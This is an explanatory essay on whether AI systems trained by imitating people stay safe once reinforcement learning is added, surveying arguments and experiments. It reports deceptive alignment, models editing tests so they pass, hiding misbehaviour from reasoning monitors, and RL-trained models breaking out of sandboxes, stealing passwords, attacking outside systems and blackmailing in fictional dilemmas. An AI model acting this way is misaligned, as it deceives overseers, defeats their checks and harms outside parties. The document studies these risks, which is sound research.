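David Krueger (2019) made the Simplicity of Optimality Argument. "Achieve X" is often a simpler description than "achieve X as a human would", and learning methods tend to select simple descriptions. An imitator might therefore model people in some situation as acting optimally, and act optimally itself in similar situations. For many goals, the optimal plan begins with gaining control over everyone who might interfere.

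Cohen and Hutter reply that the data rule this out. No person has ever planned optimally in that sense, and even someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper behaves quite differently from someone who takes over the world to make sure the paper is good. Some of the recorded actions might happen to be optimal, but the model has to fit the whole dataset. A model in which people always act like people is simpler than one in which they do so except in three special contexts, where they act like perfect planners.

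Evidence can quickly overcome an advantage in simplicity. Suppose the optimal-planner hypothesis is 20 bits simpler than the human hypothesis, which gives it about a million times more weight at the start. If it assigns each observed action half the probability that the human hypothesis does, 20 actions cancel its advantage. After 100 actions, the human hypothesis is ahead by a factor of $2^{80}$.

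Neural networks don't keep a weighted list of hypotheses, though. A network might first learn to plan in general and only later learn the human limits on planning, which would leave a dangerous period in between. The danger is smaller if the network only predicts recorded actions until training is over, because its plans have no effect before then, and greater if the system acts while it learns or its developers stop training too early.

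#### Could the planner inside the imitator act for itself?

Yudkowsky's Rational Subroutine Argument (2023) is that an imitator must be able to do what it imitates, so if it can simulate people choosing means to an end, it must contain a subroutine that can choose means to an end. That subroutine would discover that controlling people is the best means to its own ends, and would try to control them.

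Cohen and Hutter object that this confuses two kinds of planning. An imitator needs to plan the way people do, decently but a bit lazily. They also point out that a planning subroutine has to receive a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of what those actions do. Suppose an imitator is predicting the emails of somebody who buys computers for a company. It may work out which messages and payments would get the computers delivered, but the result is a set of numbers in memory, and no messages or payments have been sent. Computing the plan would also carry it out only if the listed actions were themselves writing those numbers to memory, and simulating a buyer gives no reason to define the actions that way.

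The second reply is weaker when the system is connected to tools, because a program then carries out whatever the system predicts the buyer would do. The system's safety then depends on the first reply, that the plan is one a buyer would make.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. A scientist reporting an experiment only has to read the result off an instrument, while a model predicting that result from the description of the method has to work it out. A model that predicts people very well could therefore develop abilities that people lack. "Human-level" may then be the wrong description of what goes on inside it, though this doesn't show that it would have its own aims.

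#### Could a system imitate well only in order to survive training?

The Deceptive Alignment Argument comes from Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019). Two networks could predict human actions equally well. One simulates a person and outputs the result. The other contains a "subagent" with its own goal. The subagent understands that it is in training and that wrong predictions would change its parameters. It predicts correctly to prevent those changes, then pursues its own goal once the developers deploy the system. Since both networks perform perfectly in training, the developers cannot tell from performance which one they have.

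Cohen and Hutter make two main replies. The first is that training rewards the subagent only for helping to make the next prediction, so it has no need to believe that it is part of a machine on Earth that will still exist after the next update. The network needs to model the world to predict people, but it doesn't need to model how its own outputs change the world.

The second is that the subagent couldn't protect itself. To predict human actions, the network must contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to approve that part's answer, and the paper notes that "A rock could do that." Training would therefore tend to repurpose the subagent's parameters for something more useful. The paper compares this with a network trained to name the subject of a picture and the artist on an audio recording. If the developers stop training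 it on audio, it gets worse at naming artists as the shared parameters adapt to pictures.

They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. They also note that Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deceptive alignment *might* happen, and gave examples involving RL agents rather than imitators.

The first reply is weaker once a model also learns by practising. Training on the results of whole attempts rewards a system for knowing how its actions affect later events, which pure imitation didn't require. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes current language models as RL agents that a KL penalty keeps close to a purely predictive base policy, so the case for the safety of imitators doesn't automatically extend to them. Cohen and Hutter consider RL agents that plan over the long term a serious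 extinction risk, and advise regulators to restrict those agents without placing the same burdens on imitators.

### Copying the faults, and copying badly

A system that imitates people faithfully can still be unpleasant or dangerous, because people hold grudges, deceive others to advance their own interests and try to preserve themselves. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that human-like agency in AI could reproduce and amplify harmful human tendencies. A system that learned from people might also deceive others and try to preserve itself, perhaps with greater abilities. They propose building a "Scientist AI" instead, which would explain what it observes without taking actions to imitate or please people.

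Cohen's two papers are compatible. An imitator could inherit deceit and a wish to survive and, like most people, still never try to kill everyone. But ordinary faults become more serious in a system that millions of people use. A model that deceived its user in one conversation in 10,000 would do so 10,000 times a day if it had 100 million conversations a day. Developers can leave dishonest demonstrations out of fine-tuning, but pretraining text contains a lot of lying, and a model has to learn how liars talk to predict that text well.

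Christiano raised almost the opposite worry in *Against mimicry*, that a machine may be bad at imitating what humans do well. Many human actions make sense only for someone with human abilities. A waiter can carry a full tray down the stairs at a normal pace because he feels it start to tip and corrects it. A robot with a poorer sense of touch that copies his pace will drop the tray. The robot would do better to make two slow trips, but then it would be copying the waiter less accurately.

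A language model can fail in a similar way. A doctor may state a dose without hedging because she knows it. A model that has learned her confident style but not the dose will confidently give a wrong number. The imitation objective rewards similarity to the demonstrator, so it doesn't steer a model that can't match the demonstrator toward the least harmful failure. Such failures are also a reason to doubt the premise that an advanced imitator will imitate well at everything, although they suggest a risk of accidents rather than a takeover.

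### Where a language model's decency comes from

Steven Byrnes agrees that imitation is the safer way to train AI, and this makes him more pessimistic about the future. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (April 2025), he accepts Silver and Sutton's prediction that powerful AI will consist of RL agents, but argues that nobody knows how to make such agents obey people or care about them. He contrasts these agents with language models in *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025).

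Byrnes argues that if an AI does something skilful, there has to be a reason it produced that action rather than one of the countless useless ones. For a language model, he thinks the reason is 99% that a person would have written something similar. Pretraining directly turns an observation that the next letter is "a" into a tendency to write "a". Byrnes thinks human brains have no such mechanism. People imitate because they want to, so someone may take up skateboarding when a person they admire does it, and avoid it when a person they despise does.

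An RL agent without human motives would learn only facts from watching people. Byrnes gives the example of seeing Ahmed stand in a queue and get ice cream. An observer learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but will join the queue only if they already want some. Similarly, an RL agent could learn exactly how people keep promises without coming to want to keep its own, because its wants would come from its reward. A language model, by contrast, acquires habits such as politeness and promise-keeping along with its skills, because the same text contains both.

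Byrnes supports the 99% with invented figures for a difficult mathematical proof. A random network might produce the proof with probability $10^{-50}$, a pretrained model with probability 0.1%, and a model also trained with RL with probability 30%. Pretraining therefore raises the probability by a factor of $10^{47}$, and later training raises it by a factor of 300. Pretraining accounts for about 156 of the 164 bits of improvement, or 95%. This fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that RL mostly increases how often a model produces solutions the base model could already produce.

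A 300-fold increase is still enough to change a model's character. If a pretrained model cheats in one attempt in 300 and RL rewards the cheating, the same increase could make it cheat almost every time. Byrnes recognises this danger. He divides a pretrained model's behaviour into nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that would turn to betrayal given the chance, and behaviour that is rude or incoherent. Suppose the shares are 45%, 5% and 50%. Training on human approval removes most of the third kind but doesn't favour either of the other two, so they grow to about 90% and 10%, keeping the nine-to-one ratio that came from human text. RL on tasks with checkable answers reinforces whatever succeeds, including lying and cheating, so Byrnes expects it to worsen the ratio. He cites reports from heavy users in 2025 that newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than their predecessors.

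### If the safest stage is not the most capable one

Byrnes thinks imitation limits what a system can achieve, so he doesn't conclude that developers can stay safe by relying on it. Science advances when people generate new ideas, select the ones that work and build on those. In his view, language models as of 2025 could not do this to any significant degree, because they had no way to permanently discard a mistaken belief and build on the correction.

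*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, February 2026) describes two possible routes to artificial superintelligence (ASI). If language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never go far beyond human knowledge, and developers will eventually reach superintelligence by another method. If developers do take language models that far, they will do it by making the models choose actions for their results, and the influence of human text will fade. In both cases, Byrnes argues, the resulting system will pursue its goals ruthlessly unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. If Byrnes is right, learning from people makes a system safer mainly before it becomes most powerful.

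In a discussion below the post, Byrnes illustrates the claim by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks whether they would invent new sciences, as people did after the Stone Age. They would need some way to choose which ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate, so Byrnes thinks ideas would have to be selected by their results. Over the centuries, that selection would replace what the models had learned from people.

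A commenter objected that people invented science by selecting ideas that worked, and most people aren't ruthless. A good enough imitation of people, including their social instincts, should therefore be able to do the same. It might not need to change its parameters, since people who forgot everything after an hour could still make progress by keeping careful notes. Byrnes answered that language models imitate a person at a given moment better than they imitate how a person changes. He thinks a model trained on the diaries of a thousand students of category theory, a branch of mathematics, would learn category theory and the usual misunderstandings of it, but not how to make sense of an unfamiliar subject.

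An experiment could in principle test that claim about what imitation can teach. Selecting by results is also less certain to produce ruthlessness than the dilemma implies. A program that keeps only proofs that pass a checker rewards true theorems, so lying doesn't help, but one that keeps whatever business strategies make money rewards lying whenever it is profitable. The commenter thought a safe version was possible but expected developers to produce ruthless systems by accident unless they were very careful or very lucky.

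Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disputes how sharp the break would be. Replying to *Foom & Doom 2*, he argued that developers could move gradually from language models to agents like MuZero, for instance by using a language model as one component. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari games by RL. He expects several safety methods to carry over, including training on human feedback, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) and control, which limits the damage an untrusted model can do.

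Byrnes says in his post that human feedback works on language models because it gently favours some of the behaviours they learned in pretraining over others, and that an agent built entirely by RL would have no such behaviours to select from. This objection doesn't apply to interpretability or control, which don't need the system to have learned from people. It is also weaker for a system that keeps a language model as a component, because that system would still start with human behaviour.

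## How much of what was learned from people survives practice?

A language model starts RL with human habits, but RL rewards it for results, and some of those habits get in the way of results. To limit the loss, developers usually add a KL penalty, as in InstructGPT. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, RL then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)] \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

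or, in words: the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the starting policy. With natural logarithms, the unit of divergence is the nat.

### How a rare action becomes common

Suppose a coding assistant meets a bug that is too hard for it. An honest attempt fails the tests and earns 0. Editing the tests so that they pass earns 1. The assistant learned from human programmers, so it starts by editing the tests only once in a thousand such cases. With two actions, setting the derivative of the formula above to zero gives

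$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{(r_{\text{edit}} - r_{\text{honest}})/\beta}$$

| $\beta$ | Factor applied to the odds | Chance of editing the tests after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |

Halving $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the share of such bugs on which the assistant cheats from one in eight to nearly all. Doubling the difference in reward has the same effect, so a penalty that works at low stakes may fail at higher ones. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) found the same pattern in a model of an agent that gives fixed weights to its task and to a rule of conduct. As the value of the task rises, the agent becomes almost certain to break the rule, even in situations where people never reward breaking it.

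If the starting policy gives an action zero probability, the action stays at zero however much reward it would bring, because giving it any probability would make the divergence infinite. The penalty can therefore rule out actions people would never take only if the starting policy already gives them zero probability.

### Why a copy can't rule out odd behaviour

Cohen and colleagues argued in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy kept close to a good copy of a person can still do things the person never would, because a careful imitator will not rule them out. Suppose an operator never covers the robot's camera, but the recordings can't exclude it, so the copy gives it a 1% chance. The copy is still good by the usual measure, only 0.01 nats from the operator. A policy that covers the camera 1% of the time then has zero divergence from the copy but infinite divergence from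 the operator.

The problem is worst in unfamiliar situations. A Bayesian imitator gives some weight to every hypothesis that fits its data, and more to simpler ones. Suppose every recording shows the operator folding shirts with the lights on. The recordings perfectly fit both the hypothesis that the operator always folds shirts in the usual way and the hypothesis that the operator does so until the lights go out, then does whatever earns the most reward. If the second hypothesis takes 30 more bits to describe, it keeps about a billionth of the weight of the first ($2^{-30}$), however many more recordings people make with the lights on.

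When the lights go out, RL can switch entirely to the reward-seeking behaviour, which adds about 21 nats (30 × ln 2) of divergence. This total is the same whether the behaviour then lasts a minute or a year. Cohen and colleagues proved a general version for an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis. They also proved that, as the training data grow, the simplest event without precedent gets more complex, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. More demonstrations therefore hardly raise the amount of divergence that a developer can safely allow.

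A program that plans for reward would take far more than 30 bits to write down, but long tasks also allow a lot of divergence. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens diverges from its starting policy by 1,000 nats. Replacing the KL divergence with another common measure, the total variation distance, doesn't solve the problem either. With a limit on that distance, RL raises the probability only of actions that are best for reward, even if the starting policy is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person.

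### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a real language model, Mixtral, because neural networks are not ideal Bayesian imitators. An RL agent, whose starting policy was also Mixtral, wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. A second network rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward.

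A constant penalty was hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty stopped it from learning anything. The researchers therefore set a firm limit on the agent's total divergence over each 256-token transcript, at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tended to bring an empty reply, which the rating network scored as neutral, at 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more replies. An agent used most of its allowance on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to the pattern continuing, so further empty messages used almost none of the allowance. An allowance of 20 nats was also enough for the agent to switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more replies.

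A limit of 10 nats of divergence is loose enough for an agent to turn a one-in-22,000 chance into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared transcripts and judged the original Mixtral's teaching better than the 10-nat agents' in 85% of cases and better than the 20-nat agents' in 89%. In longer transcripts, the same limit allowed less divergence per token, but silences were at least as frequent. Developers who monitor only the average divergence per token could therefore miss such a change.

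The experiment produced a rude teacher, which is far less serious than a catastrophe. It supports the claim that RL can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people don't show, with only a small departure from imitation. It doesn't test the claim that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple, which the theory also depends on. The team discarded one of the four 10-nat agents because it had not learned to earn much reward, so the results describe only agents that optimised successfully.

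Cohen and colleagues propose measuring divergence from the cautious imitator that asks for help when unsure. While its guarantee holds, that imitator is never more likely than the person to take any given action, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. The computation is still impractical, and they are reluctant to use a group of networks instead where a catastrophe is possible. The system would also sometimes have to stop and wait for a person, and staying close to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses people.

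### RL can disturb less than further copying

Some experiments suggest that RL preserves earlier learning well even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They taught each task once by SFT and once by RL, with a reward only for success and no KL penalty. They then tested abilities the new task had not exercised, such as common-sense reasoning and programming for the language model, and opening and closing drawers for the robot.

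RL left the old abilities almost unchanged. SFT reached similar scores on the new task but weakened the old abilities, most sharply after training on mathematics. To compare the methods fairly, the team trained dozens of models with different settings and looked at the best trade-offs each method achieved.

They attributed the difference to how far the trained model diverged from its starting point, measured on the new task. In a small test with images of handwritten digits, this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used. For the language models it accounted for 71%. The size of the change in the network's parameters predicted forgetting much less well.

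The digit test also shows why RL diverges less. The network had to classify each digit as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, it initially answers "4" 50% of the time, "8" 29%, "2" 1% and "9" 20%. RL can succeed by dropping "9" and scaling up the other answers in proportion, a divergence of 0.22 nats. If the SFT examples label every even digit "2", the network has to move almost all its probability to an answer it rarely gave, a divergence of 4.6 nats. When Shenfeld and colleagues instead chose the SFT labels to keep the divergence as low as possible, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. The benefit therefore comes from learning a solution close to the original model, which RL tends to find because it trains on the model's own attempts.

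This is compatible with the silent teacher, where a small divergence produced a large change in behaviour. Finding the nearest rewarded solution is good only if the reward excludes bad solutions. Suppose a model fixes a hard bug in 1% of attempts, edits the tests in 3%, and fails in the rest. The nearest policy that always earns the reward keeps the same ratio of fixes to test edits, so it edits the tests 75% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues mainly measured skills rather than norms, and did not test models as large as today's leading systems.

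### When cheating during practice spreads

A model that learns reward hacking on one task may also behave worse on others. In a 2025 experiment that Brennan and colleagues cite, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models to exploit coding tests, and the models then misbehaved in unrelated safety tests. Further fine-tuning corrected the models' behaviour in conversation but, according to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), not in other settings.

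MacDiarmid and other Anthropic researchers then tried this on a larger scale in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). They used RL to train a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models in 80 environments from the company's real training process, all of which they knew allowed cheating. They regard the result as a plausible picture of a normal training run in which nobody had worked to prevent reward hacking.

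The model learned to cheat, and in simulations it then broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), stole passwords, and attacked the computers of outside organisations to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward, tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on building biological weapons, and tried to get around safety monitoring. In one simulation it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but had stopped for ethical reasons. The model checked that the target seemed real, then attacked it. Before the hackable training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

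Much of the model's earlier good behaviour also survived. The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no high reward for misbehaving, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. This makes the damage hard to find, because an ordinary test of a model's behaviour may not include a clear grader.

Their simulations imitate real incidents. In the summer of 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Investigators found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding or deceiving the system that graded them, but they also recorded refusals and restraint. As Brennan and colleagues point out, these observations don't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour. Qi and colleagues claim only that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor.

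They recommend searching training environments for loopholes, monitoring the model's attempts during training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that a certain shortcut is acceptable. A model that takes the shortcut is then following instructions, so it has less reason to learn that breaking rules is rewarded. None of these measures eliminates the problem. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reports that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

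Brennan and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The overview gives no cause for the change, and it rates Astra as better aligned overall.

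### Do values taught early persist?

Brennan and colleagues studied how long a learned rule of conduct lasts when later training rewards only the task. Their simplest learner counts what its surroundings have rewarded. If it has met 100 conflicts between finishing a task and keeping a rule, and people rewarded keeping the rule in 90 of them, it breaks the rule 10% of the time. Each later conflict in a task-only environment adds one to the count for breaking the rule. After 20 of these conflicts it breaks the rule 25% of the time, and after 80 it does so half the time. With ten times as much experience of people, it would take 800 conflicts to reach half.

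A learner that remembers only its last 100 conflicts gains nothing from the longer upbringing, and reaches the halfway point after about 45. Tests with small neural networks also suggested that memory matters, but Brennan and colleagues don't claim that deployed language models work this way. In either case, violations become more frequent long before the learner stops following the rule most of the time.

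Most evidence from language models concerns values that researchers taught on purpose, often with documents written by another model, so it shows how well early training lasts and only indirectly how well human examples do. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites a 2025 result by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) suggests that starting early may also help because a model that already has values close to the intended ones may be less likely to pick up a bad goal during fine-tuning and then hide it to protect it from further training.

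*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models that learned values from the start of pretraining. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened those values, but the models kept their lead over models that had learned values later. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model break its rules, did not last in any of the models, and the success rate of these prompts rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry training brought the rate back to about 2%. InstructGPT's continued training on pretraining text works on the same principle. The chemistry training was not RL, however.

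The subject of the later training also matters. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters learned compassion for animals between pretraining and fine-tuning. Training it to be helpful, with either SFT or RL, weakened this value considerably, while training it to program left the value intact. This suggests that values unrelated to the practised task may survive, but the result comes from one model and one set of documents.

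*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning could override a principle learned from documents. The models assigned crews to trading ships in an invented world. Some were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice. When the principles later led to different choices, a model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%, even though the model had been trained on 190 million tokens about the charter.

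RL weakened the effect even though the charter and the cheapest-crew rule again both gave the right answer on the training tasks. In a model that answered without written reasoning, reading about the charter raised its use by 34% after SFT but by only 8% after RL. Picking the cheapest crew is easier than applying a charter with seven clauses, so the model may have shifted to the easier rule during RL, though Baines and colleagues did not establish this. When models reasoned in writing, 256 steps of RL reduced the benefit only slightly. Some models quoted the charter in their reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew.

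The models that abandoned the charter after the 2% change described and endorsed it in conversation about as readily as those that still followed it. A developer can't tell from what a model says about its values whether it still acts on them after practice. These experiments used an artificial task and, for most conditions, one training run.

Other results are mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's models, which had sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional dilemmas. According to Baines and colleagues, training on documents about the model's constitution, a written statement of its intended values, improved its behaviour in new situations, and the improvement could persist through later RL. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found instead that the effects of such documents tend to disappear once a model trains to reason. The two companies'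 methods differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters. In separate work on repairing alignment failures automatically, Anthropic notes that it did not test whether the repairs last through extensive RL on other tasks.

### Would less RL make a system safer?

Reinforcement learning (RL) reinforces deception whenever deception succeeds, so some safety researchers conclude that developers should use as little RL as possible. The dispute is about systems of equal capability, because comparing a strong system trained with RL to a weak one trained without it would prove little.

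Critics reply that avoiding RL carries its own risk. RL makes a model better at using what it knows, so without it, a developer would need a model with much more knowledge and understanding to do the same work. That model might be more dangerous if it turned against its users. Supporters of less RL answer that developers should first decide what level of capability is too dangerous to build, then choose the safest way to build anything below that level.

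Others think safety depends on how much freedom the reward leaves, not on the amount of RL. Suppose a simulated robot has to walk up a mountain. If it is rewarded for every well-placed step, it has little chance to do anything surprising, and with a detailed enough reward, RL becomes almost the same as copying. If it is rewarded only for reaching the summit, it can use any method, including exploiting an error in the simulator to launch itself through the air. A beginner seldom learns anything from a reward that loose, but a method can have enough structure to succeed and still enough freedom to surprise its designers, as with MuZero, a game-playing program whose moves nobody could predict from its source code.

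A fair test would compare two models with equal scores on the same tasks, one with strong pretraining and little RL and the other with weak pretraining and a lot of RL, and measure how often each cheats when a grader is in view. Qi and colleagues compared one model before and after RL in hackable environments. Their comparison shows the danger of rewarding cheating, but it doesn't show whether RL that rewards honest work is also dangerous.

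Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers whether distillation could keep the skills a model learned from RL and discard the bad habits. Developers could remove examples of cheating from the RL-trained model's outputs, then train the original base model on the rest. The new model would never have been rewarded for cheating. But as the owl experiment showed, filtering may not remove hidden habits when the two models share a base model.
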